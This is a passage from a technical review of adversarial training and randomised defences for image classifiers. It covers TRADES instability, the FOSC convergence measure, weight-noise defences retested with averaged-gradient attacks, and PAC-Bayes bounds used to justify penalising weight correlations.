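A shared objective can't be a sufficient cause, however. Ordinary PGD training also minimises the loss that its attack maximises, and its runs on CIFAR-10 agree to within a few tenths of a point. TRADES differs in another respect that could matter. The difference between the two outputs is zero at the clean image, and for a small change $\delta$ it grows roughly like

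$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is in each direction. The gradient is then about $H\delta$, so the direction of the first attack step depends on the tiny random start. An attack on the label normally has a useful gradient from the beginning. Switching to the label would therefore change both the objective and the quality of the first step. Keeping the TRADES attack but starting it from a random point across the whole budget would help to separate the two explanations.

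### Measuring whether the attack has converged

To diagnose the failure during training, Li and colleagues use the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced it to measure how well an attack has solved the inner maximisation. Let $x^0$ be the clean image, $x^k$ the attacked image after $k$ steps, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at $x^k$. Then

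$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\langle x-x^k,\,g\rangle=\epsilon\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\,g\rangle .$$

The first expression is the largest further increase in loss that the gradient predicts within the budget. The second, which is easier to compute, multiplies the sum of the absolute gradient values by $\epsilon$ and subtracts the increase that the same gradient predicts for the current perturbation.

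Consider an image of two pixels with a budget of 8 and a gradient of $(0.5,-0.2)$. If the attack has moved the pixels by $(+8,-8)$, both have gone as far as they can in the direction that raises the loss, and

$$c=8\times0.7-(4+1.6)=0 .$$

If the attack moved the pixels by $(+8,+8)$ instead, the result is $5.6-(4-1.6)=3.2$. The second pixel is at the wrong limit, and moving it 16 units to the other one would raise the loss by $16\times0.2=3.2$ if the gradient stayed the same.

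FOSC is never negative. It is zero when the gradient itself is zero, or when every pixel with a nonzero gradient is at the limit the gradient points to, as in the first calculation. Wang and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD and sorted the resulting adversarial examples into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. The network had lower accuracy and higher loss on the groups with lower FOSC, where the attacks had converged better.

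A high FOSC value in a TRADES run is a warning because the attack has finished its steps while the gradient still predicts a large increase in the loss. This is likely on a rough loss surface, where the gradient changes direction over short distances and the attack moves back and forth. A low value is less informative. If a network masks its gradients by making them vanish, FOSC is close to zero even when harmful perturbations exist. FOSC can also be zero at a local maximum far from the worst case.

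The scale of FOSC also depends on the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies FOSC by ten without changing which perturbations work, so a threshold has to suit the network, dataset and loss. The name "FOSC" can also refer to different quantities. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites the TRADES result and uses "FOSC" for the average length of the gradient, which can be large even when an attack has fully converged.

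### Runs that recover unaided

Li and colleagues found that some unstable runs became stable again, after which PGD no longer overestimated their robustness.

Because unstable runs can recover, the measured failure rate depends on when training stops. A run that counts as unstable at one epoch may count as stable later, so counts from the end of training can miss some failures. If PGD accuracy is inflated while the gradients are masked, selecting the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy will tend to choose one from that period, even if the final network is sound. Selecting on held-out images doesn't solve this, because PGD overestimates robustness on those images too. Testing a few late checkpoints with Square Attack before choosing among them would be a sensible precaution.

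### Adding noise when FOSC is high

The recoveries prompted Li and colleagues to try to induce one. They recommend adding Gaussian noise to the input images when FOSC passes a threshold.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* had already proposed a way to detect and repair failures in single-step training. Every 20 batches, the method measures PGD accuracy on a batch of validation images. If accuracy has dropped by more than 10 points, it trains with ten-step PGD for the next 20 batches. A drop in PGD accuracy would be a poor warning sign for TRADES, because a failed run can keep a high PGD accuracy.

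The noise may work by moving the images away from the points around which the loss surface has become distorted. The attack can then find harmful perturbations again, and training on them may undo the distortion.

The noise could reduce the spread across runs by making sound runs agree more closely, or only by removing failures. Comparing repaired runs with runs that never failed would show whether it does the former. Removing failures can be enough to shrink the overall spread enormously. If a fraction $q$ of runs fails, failed runs score $\Delta$ points lower, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of $s_0$, then

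$$s^2=q(1-q)\,\Delta^2+s_0^2 .$$

Suppose 30% of runs fail, with $\Delta=10$ and $s_0=0.2$. The overall standard deviation is then about 4.6 points, and a repair that always works reduces it to 0.2. If all runs at a given setting fail, there is no mixture of good and bad runs, so a successful repair would raise the mean by ten points but might not change the spread.

Some runs recover without the noise, so its success rate has to be compared with the recovery rate of runs that don't receive it. The best test would be to save a network when FOSC first crosses the threshold, then continue training from that copy many times, with and without the noise. Replacing the noise with a few batches of the label-based attack would show whether recovery requires noise specifically or whether any strong disturbance would work.

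The noise should add little computation, since FOSC needs only one gradient at the finished adversarial example and the noise itself takes almost no computation. The simplest alternative is to test each finished network and retrain if it failed. This takes an average of two runs per sound network if half of all runs fail, and ten if 90% fail. Li and colleagues also suggest adjusting the settings to make failures rarer. Raising $\beta$ is one way, but it usually lowers clean accuracy.

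## Random noise in the weights

Some defences add noise to the network's weights instead of its images. Jin and colleagues add it only during training, while the older defences parametric noise injection, Adv-BNN and weight-covariance alignment keep it at prediction time. When researchers retested two of these defences with attacks that average the gradients, the reported gains in robustness disappeared.

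### What small noise does on average

The function $f(\theta)=\theta^3$ has the value 8 at $\theta=2$. Suppose the noise $u$ is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. A Taylor expansion splits the noisy value into terms with rising powers of $u$:

$$f(\theta+u)=f(\theta)+f'(\theta)\,u+\tfrac12 f''(\theta)\,u^2+\dots$$

Here $f'(2)=12$ and $f''(2)=12$, which gives the following:

| Noise | Zeroth-order term | First-order term | Second-order term | Remainder | Total |
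| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.1 | 8 | +1.2 | +0.06 | +0.001 | 9.261 |
| −0.1 | 8 | −1.2 | +0.06 | −0.001 | 6.859 |
| Average | 8 | 0 | +0.06 | 0 | 8.060 |

The first-order term has by far the largest effect in any single draw, but it averages to zero across draws. This leaves an average change of half the noise variance times the second derivative, $\tfrac12\times0.01\times12=0.06$. With many weights and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each, the average change is about $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each weight. Minimising a noisy loss therefore favours weights where the loss has little curvature. Many researchers associate such flat regions with better accuracy on new data, and Jin and colleagues designed their method to find them.

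The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is small for one weight but not obviously small for a whole network. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the noise vector has a length of about 33. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network whose accuracy fell to chance when the noise, apparently in its parameters, reached only 0.02 at test time. Restoring its accuracy required training with noise. So the higher-order terms that the Taylor method drops may matter in practice.

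### The Taylor method

Jin and colleagues start from TRADES and put the noise in its robustness term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)+\tfrac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_u\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta+u}(x),\,f_{\theta+u}(x')\big)\Big]$$

The accuracy term has no noise, on the assumption that small noise leaves clean accuracy alone. For each mini-batch, the method does the following:

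1. Draw one noise vector $u$ and add it to the weights.
2. Run the ten-step TRADES attack on the network with weights $\theta+u$. The noise stays the same throughout the attack.
3. Expand the outputs on the clean image and the attacked image around the mean weights $\theta$, up to second order.
4. Penalise differences between the two expansions, order by order. The zeroth-order penalty is the usual TRADES term with a weight of 6. The first-order penalty has a weight of $\eta$, and the second-order penalty has $\eta/2$.
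5. Update $\theta$.

The expansion is meant to separate the weights from the noise, so that training can account for many nearby networks without running each one. With only the zeroth-order penalty, the method is almost the same as TRADES, except that it attacks a slightly different network from the one it trains.

### A gap in the derivation

To get separate penalties, Jin and colleagues need to replace the loss of a sum with a sum of losses. They appeal to local convexity and Jensen's inequality, and write

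$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\sum_i a_i,\;\sum_i b_i\Big)\le\sum_i\mathcal{L}(a_i,b_i).$$

Jensen's inequality states that a convex function's value at an average is no greater than the average of its values. The square function is convex, but its value at a sum can exceed the sum of its values, since $(1+1)^2=4$ while $1^2+1^2=2$. Applied to a sum of two numbers, Jensen's inequality gives a bound in which each number is doubled inside the loss, as in $(a+b)^2\le\tfrac12(2a)^2+\tfrac12(2b)^2$. The inequality in the paper requires a property beyond convexity, which the absolute value has but the square does not.

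Cross-entropy, the loss that Jin and colleagues use, can also violate it. Suppose a two-class network outputs a single score, which the logistic function turns into a probability. If the clean score is 1 and the attacked score is −5, the cross-entropy between the two outputs is 3.66. The losses for two such pairs add up to 7.32, but adding the scores first gives 2 and −10, and the cross-entropy is then 8.81.

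The problem also affects the terms of the expansion itself. Let $D$ be the difference between the clean and attacked outputs in a network with one weight, and let the loss be $D^2$. Up to second order in the expansion of $D$, the average over Gaussian noise is

$$D^2+\sigma^2\big(D'^2+D\,D''\big)+\tfrac34\sigma^4D''^2,$$

while the paper's three terms come to

$$D^2+\sigma^2D'^2+\tfrac32\sigma^4D''^2 .$$

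The paper's version omits the cross term $\sigma^2DD''$, which at $\sigma=0.01$ is usually far larger than anything multiplied by $\sigma^4$. For $D=1$, $D'=0$ and $D''=2$, the true average loss is 1.0002, which exceeds the supposed upper bound of 1.00000006. The difference is tiny, but it means the paper's expression isn't an upper bound on the average loss.

The first-order penalty still makes sense as a heuristic. It is small when the clean and attacked outputs respond to weight changes in the same way, so a small weight change doesn't create a new gap between them. For the squared loss, $\sigma^2D'^2$ is part of the average. The second-order penalty has less support because it replaces the cross term with something much weaker.

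In the paper's appendix, Jin and colleagues add up the differences between derivatives within each row of a weight matrix, because comparing all the derivatives separately would take a lot of computation. Differences of +3 and −3 then cancel, although the two sets of derivatives are far apart. They insert these sums into a cross-entropy with the network's outputs. The resulting losses contain neither $u$ nor $\sigma$, so if training uses them as printed, the noise affects only the attack, and $\eta$ alone sets the strength of the extra penalties.

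There is also little direct evidence that the method finds flat regions in weight space. The paper's loss plots look flatter than those for TRADES, but their axes are changes to the image, not to the weights. An appendix sketches an information-theoretic argument for random weights, but Jin and colleagues call it un-rigorous and do not claim it as a contribution. The evidence for the method is therefore its measured accuracy.

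### Accuracy gains and missing spreads

The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the per-pixel budget of 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation trains the network at weights shifted to raise the loss.

| Network and dataset | Baseline | Baseline alone | With first-order penalty | With both penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.2 |
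| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with weight perturbation | 56.2 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 26.9 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | TRADES with weight perturbation | 28.6 | 29.8 | 30.2 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 46.4 | not reported | 47.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with weight perturbation | 47.7 | not reported | 49.4 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 44.3 | not reported | 44.4 |
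| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with weight perturbation | 46.3 | not reported | 46.5 |

On the WideResNet, the first-order penalty accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the second-order penalty changes the score by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. Clean accuracy also rises in all eight comparisons, by about 1 to 4 points. The robustness gain doesn't seem to come from masked gradients, because a ResNet-18 trained with the method kept 57.03% accuracy under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, compared with 56.06% for TRADES.

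Jin and colleagues ran every experiment three times but omitted the standard deviations because they are "very small (< 0.40%)". If the standard deviation were as high as 0.4 points, a difference between two sets of three runs would have to exceed about 0.9 points to be significant. The WideResNet and MobileNetV2 gains exceed that, but the VGG16 gains (0.1 and 0.2 points) and the gains against attacks that limit the overall length of the change (0.4 to 0.7 points) do not. The smaller gains could still be real if the true standard deviation is well below 0.4 points.

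The scores come from the best of about 37 checkpoints in the second half of each run, so they are probably a little too high. Jin and colleagues also chose $\eta$ from results on CIFAR-10 test images, which creates a similar problem. With both penalties on a ResNet-18, the AutoAttack scores for five rising values of $\eta$ were 48.4, 49.7, 50.3, 48.9 and 49.6. The scores rise, fall and rise again, so the best value's lead may be partly luck. This affects the WideResNet results less, because Jin and colleagues had already fixed $\eta$ by then.

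The paper is also inconsistent when it compares the new method with an earlier result for weight averaging. The text gives the new method's score under AutoAttack as 50.8%, but the table it refers to has 50.3%. The lead over the earlier 49.44% is therefore 0.9 points, not 1.4.

None of these results shows that the spread across runs fell. The remark about 0.40% gives one upper limit for all runs and no separate figure for TRADES, so the spreads cannot be compared. Jin and colleagues argue that noise smooths the weight updates, but they do not report how much the updates vary within a run.

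It is also unclear how much the noise contributes. The baseline is ordinary TRADES, which has neither noise in the attack nor the extra penalties, so each comparison changes both. Training with only the penalties or only the noisy attack would separate their effects. An attack aimed at $\theta+u$ may be slightly weaker against $\theta$, which could explain some of the higher clean accuracy.

### Noise that stays on at prediction time

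Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let the network learn how much noise to use. For each weight $v_i$ in a layer, the network uses

$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha\,\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and $\alpha$ is a learned number, one per layer. (The symbol $\eta$ is noise here, not the penalty weight of the Taylor method.) If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, each weight gets fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 every time the network runs.

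Ordinary training tends to remove such noise, because it makes the training loss worse. When Rakin and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on clean CIFAR-10 images, every $\alpha$ shrank to less than 0.01, and accuracy under PGD was zero. When they gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss and kept the noise on in both the attack and the weight update, the first five layers kept values of $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.77. Training failed in a different way when they left the noise out of the attack. One layer's $\alpha$ grew to 5.9, and clean accuracy fell to 71%.

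The successful version scored 45.94% under seven-step PGD, compared with 39.14% for plain adversarial training. With the noise switched off, the same network scored 31.45%. Rakin and colleagues repeated this on seven networks of different depths and widths. With the noise off, six of the seven were less robust than with plain adversarial training, and only the deepest, a ResNet-56, was more robust (41.6% vs. 40.1%). If the noise helped mainly by improving training, the networks should have kept more of the gain with the noise off.

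Their ± values seem to reflect variation across repeated tests of one network, rather than across retrained networks. The 45.94 ± 0.11, for example, comes from five trials, which they ran because both the noise and PGD are random.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights. Each weight has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $e^{s_i}$, and training adjusts both. The network draws its weights as

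$$\theta_i=\mu_i+e^{s_i}\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

Besides the loss on attacked images, the objective includes a penalty for moving the distribution away from a fixed Gaussian prior, which stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero. The distribution treats all weights as independent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor approximation for convolutional networks, whose weights within a filter seem highly correlated. They claim a 14% improvement in accuracy over plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.035, or about 9/255.

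### Why more attack steps are not enough

An attacker who doesn't know which noise the network will draw needs an image that raises the loss on average. Liu and colleagues correctly make this the goal of their PGD attack, which draws new weights at every step and uses the gradient from that one draw, much as stochastic gradient descent uses one mini-batch at a time. Stochastic gradient descent can average out the noise by taking smaller and smaller steps, but PGD usually takes steps of a fixed size.

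Suppose one pixel's gradient averages +0.2 over draws of the weight noise, with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. If the attack moves the pixel by 2 at each step and clips the change at ±8, the pixel spends just 29% of its time in the long run at +8, where it raises the loss most, and taking more steps doesn't help. Averaging the gradient over 25 draws divides its standard deviation by five, so the sign is right 84% of the time and the pixel spends 81% of its time at +8. The calculation assumes that the gradient's mean and standard deviation stay the same as the pixel moves.

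The averaged gradient is

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x L\big(f(x,z_t),\,y\big),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_T$ are separate draws of the noise. Papers on attacks call this expectation over transformation, or EOT. It multiplies the cost of each attack step by $T$.

Rakin and colleagues concluded that the gain from their noise did not come mainly from misleading the attack. Their defence showed none of the five common warning signs of obfuscated gradients. When they raised the number of PGD steps to 100, accuracy stopped falling after about 40 steps and stayed above that of plain adversarial training. They reasoned that if the gradient from a single draw were the problem, enough steps would eventually break the defence. The wandering pixel is a counterexample to that reasoning. Popovic and colleagues used this same defence, parametric noise injection, to show that the five warning signs are not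 a sufficient test.

### Retests with averaged gradients

Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without parametric noise injection on ImageNet photographs. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, retested the trained networks that Liu and colleagues had released for STL-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Defence and test | Plain adversarial training | With noise, one draw per step | With noise, averaged gradients |
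| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise injection, ResNet-50, 100 classes, 2/255 | 65.44 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| Noise injection, ResNet-50, 100 classes, 4/255 | 50.94 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| Noise injection, DeiT-S transformer, 1,000 classes, 4/255 | 27.24 | 31.07 | 25.90 |
| Adv-BNN, STL-10, budget 0.035 | 30.6 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| Adv-BNN, STL-10, budget 0.07 | 10.8 | 21.1 | 8.6 |

In each row, the noisy network is more robust than its baseline when the attack uses one noise draw per step, but it loses that advantage when the attack averages over several draws. On the ResNet-50 at 4/255, it goes from 9.7 points ahead to 6.4 points behind. Popovic and colleagues averaged over 25 draws for the ResNet-50 but only 5 for the transformer, so the transformer's score could fall further with more draws. They also varied where they added the noise and how many weights shared one $\alpha$. Under ten-step PGD with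 averaging, all 16 noisy networks were less robust than their baselines.

All 16 also had higher clean accuracy, by between 0.3 and 4.4 points, probably because the noise weakened the attack during training as well as testing. A network trained on weaker adversarial examples has higher clean accuracy and less robustness, much as if it had trained with a smaller budget.

Zimmermann's last experiment supports this explanation. He retrained Adv-BNN using averaged gradients in the training attack. Clean accuracy fell from 59.9% to 53.2%, close to the 53.9% of plain adversarial training. Robust accuracy under the averaged attack rose from 30.3% to 31.2% at the smaller budget and from 8.6% to 13.4% at the larger one. The retrained network was slightly more robust than plain adversarial training at both budgets, but Zimmermann cautions that the choice of settings may account for the difference.

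His comparison has two limitations. He tuned the settings of plain adversarial training and got a stronger baseline than Liu and colleagues had reported, so some of Adv-BNN's original lead came from a weak baseline rather than a weak attack. He also tested only STL-10, because the published code for the other datasets had problems. He therefore did not test the 14% claim for CIFAR-10, which relied on the same attack.

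### Correlated noise before the last layer

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, add noise to the features that enter the last layer, not to the weights. The weights matter because training aligns them with the noise. For features $\phi(x)$, the network's scores are

$$h(x)=W\big(\phi(x)+z\big)+b,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma).$$

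The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ allows the noise in different features to be correlated, and training learns it together with $W$. The method uses no adversarial examples. Instead, it adds a reward for noise that reaches the scores:

$$\sum_i\ln\big(w_i^{\top}\Sigma\,w_i\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the row of $W$ for class $i$, and $w_i^{\top}\Sigma w_i$ is the variance of that class's score. A penalty on large values keeps training from inflating $w_i$ or $\Sigma$ without limit.

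The justification is a theorem for two classes. The score is Gaussian with standard deviation $s=\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}$, and the network is wrong when the score has the wrong sign. If an attacker can shift the average score by at most $\Delta$, the probability of an error rises by at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

because a Gaussian density is never higher than $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$. More noise in the score makes this limit smaller.

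However, the theorem limits the increase in errors and not their total number. Suppose that the average score on a clean image is 2 on the correct side and an attacker can lower it to 1:

| Noise in the score, $s$ | Error on the clean image | Error under attack | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points |
| 4 | 30.9% | 40.1% | 9.3 points |

Larger noise reduces the increase but makes the network perform worse both with and without an attack. Training also minimises the ordinary classification loss, which favours smaller noise, so experiments must show whether the balance is good. The theorem takes $\Delta$ as given, and the training loss does not directly limit it.

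Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged gradients over 50 draws in their own tests, because the measured performance began to level off at around 35 and settled at 40. Their PGD attack took only ten steps, though, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. They also took the scores for Adv-BNN and parametric noise injection from an earlier paper, so the methods they compared may not all have been tested with the same attack.

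This noise has a mean of zero and enters just before a linear layer, so the average scores are exactly those of the network without noise, and an attacker can attack that network instead of averaging. *Efficient Calculation of Adversarial Examples for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) similarly sets every noisy weight to its mean and attacks the resulting fixed network. This takes one gradient per step, but it is only an approximation when the noise passes through many nonlinear layers.

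In *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) added learned noise to the input pixels instead of the weights. In a preliminary experiment, their networks were less robust against averaged gradients. They still expected the noise to help training, because it can disrupt the specific pattern that a single-step attack produces and keep the network from learning to obfuscate its gradients.

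### Newer tests of random defences

In 2025 and 2026, researchers examined similar problems in other random defences. Many of these use purification, in which a generative model cleans the image before classification. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that averaging is not enough for them. The attack optimises the image against some random draws, but the defence then uses a different one, so the attack works only as far as its result transfers between draws. Perturbations made under different draws had an average correlation of 0.08. Perturbations made under one fixed draw and tested under another gave about the same robustness as earlier papers had reported.

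How much the noise helps depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Noise that is redrawn each time is unpredictable, which is a real obstacle for an attacker with a single attempt. But an altered image that fools the network on 20% of draws has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A robustness figure for a randomised network is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts it assumes.

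The final scoring is also a source of error. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) notes that testing a purification defence with only one draw per image gives high-variance estimates. An image that the network gets right on 60% of draws counts as either fully robust or fully broken. The paper proposes saving the attacked images and testing them on as many draws as needed. Rescoring the images from one published attack this way gave substantially higher robust accuracy than originally reported, so careless handling of randomness can make a defence look worse as well as better.

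*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), an example of current practice, presents a random defence called OPL and tests it with PGD, using five restarts and five draws per gradient. It also uses the version of AutoAttack for randomised networks, Square Attack and transferred attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy falls steadily from 79.80% with 10 PGD steps to 76.10% with 100, which the paper interprets as a sign of informative gradients. But accuracy also fell with more steps in the tests by Rakin and colleagues, and averaging still removed the gain. In the one-pixel example, five draws give the right sign only 67% of the time. Repeating the attack with 25 and then 50 draws would better test whether the 76.10% holds.

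## Penalising correlations between weights

Second-order statistics optimisation (S²O) treats a network's weights as random variables and adds a penalty to adversarial training to reduce the correlations between them. It adds no noise to the weights. *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2022) proposed the method, and *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) extended it with a different proof and more experiments. Three of the authors also worked on the Taylor method.

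S²O usually raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by about one percentage point. Its theory explains that gain poorly, because the bound it relies on gives little reason to lower the correlations between weights.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes (probably approximately correct Bayesian) bound limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. It uses two probability distributions over weights. The prior $P$ must be fixed before training. The posterior $Q$ is centred on the trained weights $w$, so its samples have the form $w+u$, where $u$ is random noise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. If the divergence is small, the training data had little influence on the weights, so the network can't have memorised much.

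Jin and colleagues start from a version that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples:

$$L_0\le\hat L_\gamma+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(6m/\delta)}{m-1}}$$

Here $L_0$ is the error rate on new data, and $\hat L_\gamma$ is the share of training examples on which the correct class's score does not exceed every other score by more than a margin $\gamma$. The final network contains no noise, but it must tolerate noise well enough that, with probability at least 1/2, $u$ changes every score on every image by less than $\gamma/4$.

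Suppose a network has one weight, which training moved from 0 to 0.5, and both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The KL divergence is $0.5^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 12.5 for $\sigma=0.1$ but only 0.5 for $\sigma=0.5$. The bound is therefore smaller for a network that tolerates more noise. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) describes reducing such a complexity term as minimising an upper bound on the test error, rather than minimising only the training error.

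An error rate can't exceed 1, so with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images the bound is useless unless the KL divergence is below about 3,100, which is very small for a network with 11 million weights.

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) extended this approach to attacked images. Suppose noise in the weights changes the scores for an image $x$ by at most $A\|x\|$. An attacked image has length at most $\|x\|+\epsilon$, so the same noise changes the worst score under attack by at most $A(\|x\|+\epsilon)$. The proof compares scores, not gradients, so it is unaffected by the kinks that cause trouble for algorithmic stability. However, the bounds exceed $10^9$ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

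### Adding correlations to the bound

These proofs give every weight independent noise of the same size. Jin and colleagues consider this unrealistic and let the noise within a layer be correlated. A matrix $R$ holds the correlations, with ones on its diagonal. If the prior keeps independent noise with the same $\sigma$, the KL divergence for a layer is

$$\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}-\tfrac12\ln\det R .$$

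(Both papers leave out the ½ before the logarithm, which only makes the bound looser.)

The determinant of $R$ is 1 for independent noise and lower for correlated noise, so correlation increases the second term. Correlated noise can also push many weights in a harmful direction at once, so the proof requires a smaller $\sigma$, which increases the first term. The size of this reduction in $\sigma$ depends on the spectral norms (largest eigenvalues) of two matrices, $R^c$ and $R^r$, which describe correlations between the columns and between the rows of the layer's weight matrix.

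A layer with two inputs and one output has only two weights. If their noise has correlation $r$, then

$$R=R^c=\begin{pmatrix}1&r\\r&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $1+r$ and $1-r$. The squared Frobenius norm in the table is the sum of the squares of all four entries.

| Correlation $r$ | Squared Frobenius norm, $2+2r^2$ | Spectral norm, $1+r$ | Determinant, $1-r^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
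| 0.6 | 2.72 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 2.08 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Lowering the correlation from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces both norms and raises the determinant, and all of these changes lower the bound.

The idea predates its use in adversarial training. *How does Weight Correlation Affect the Generalisation Ability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, derived a bound for ordinary training using a matrix with a single correlation value throughout, and proposed penalising that correlation. *Weight Expansion* (2022) used a correlated posterior to study dropout, which switches off random units during training. That paper also cites 2016 work that optimised a PAC-Bayes bound with a full covariance matrix.

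### Why the bound gives little support to the penalty

Jin and colleagues argue that lower correlations tighten the bound and should therefore make networks more robust. But the noise $u$ is chosen for the proof and is not a property of the network. Jin and colleagues themselves noted in 2022 that the inequality holds for any prior and posterior, and that the choice affects only its tightness. One can therefore choose independent noise for any trained network and get a valid bound.

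Independent noise also gives the lowest bound their theorem allows for a given set of weights, since it maximises the determinant and minimises both spectral norms. In the two-weight layer, the bound's main term contains the factor $(\sqrt{1+r}+\sqrt2)^2$, which is 7.2 at a correlation of 0.6, 6.3 at 0.2 and 5.8 at zero. Reducing the correlation from 0.6 to 0.2 only brings the bound closer to the zero-correlation bound, which already held for the same weights.

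The 2026 bound is tighter than the 2022 bound because it adopts the proof technique of *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, which removes a large factor that depended on the attack.

Correlated noise can improve a PAC-Bayes bound if the proof accounts for which directions in weight space the network is sensitive to. Suppose the output depends only on the sum of two weights. Noise with a correlation of −0.9 mostly cancels in the sum, so $\sigma$ can be 3.2 times as large with the same effect on the output. The first term of the KL divergence falls to a tenth of its value, and the determinant term adds only 0.83. Such a bound would be tighter with strong correlations that match the shape of the loss. The proof by Jin and colleagues can't make use of these correlations because it uses only the size of the noise.

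### From the bound to the algorithm

The penalty that S²O applies is also several steps removed from the bound:

| Step | Support |
| --- | --- |
| The determinant and spectral norms enter a bound on robust error | proved for ReLU networks and attacks with an L2 budget |
| $R$ is a weighted average of correlations from clean and attacked images | assumed |
| A lower Frobenius norm improves the determinant and spectral norms | proved for equal correlations, simulated for small matrices, false in general |
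| The covariance of the weights is the inverse of the Hessian | an approximation that applies near a minimum |
| The average Hessian splits into two factors | assumed |
| One of the two factors is enough | assumed |
| The last layer is enough | assumed, to save computation |

Clean and attacked images give different estimates of the correlation matrix, and Jin and colleagues average the two matrices with an unknown weight. They also write the noise as an average of two noises, which can't be literally true unless the two are identical, because averaging different noises reduces the variance. The proof requires only the average of the matrices.

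**The Frobenius norm.** The determinant and the spectral norms are expensive to optimise during training, so S²O lowers the squared Frobenius norm instead. Jin and colleagues prove that this works when all correlations in a matrix are equal. For the general case, they drew 10,000 random matrices for nine weights and found that the relationship held approximately. There are exceptions with as few as three weights:

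| Correlations | Squared Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Determinant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pair at 0.9, the others at 0 | 4.62 | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| All pairs at 0.5 | 4.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| All pairs at −0.49 | 4.44 | 1.49 | 0.04 |

The Frobenius norm falls with each row, but the spectral norm rises between the first two rows and the determinant falls between the last two. The Frobenius norm is still a sensible rough substitute, since it reaches its minimum only when all correlations are zero.

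The next step uses the Laplace approximation to estimate the covariance of the weights from the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, a change $u$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12u^\top Hu$, where the Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights (the Taylor method uses second derivatives of the network's outputs). If the probability of a set of weights falls exponentially with the loss, the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $H^{-1}$. For a single weight, a second derivative of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and one of 4 gives 0.5.

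This reasoning holds only if the weights are at a minimum. S²O applies it throughout training, and to both the clean and adversarial losses at the same weights, which are unlikely to minimise both.

**The Kronecker factorisation.** For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up several terabytes. For a single image, however, it splits exactly into two small matrices:

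$$H=aa^\top\otimes G$$

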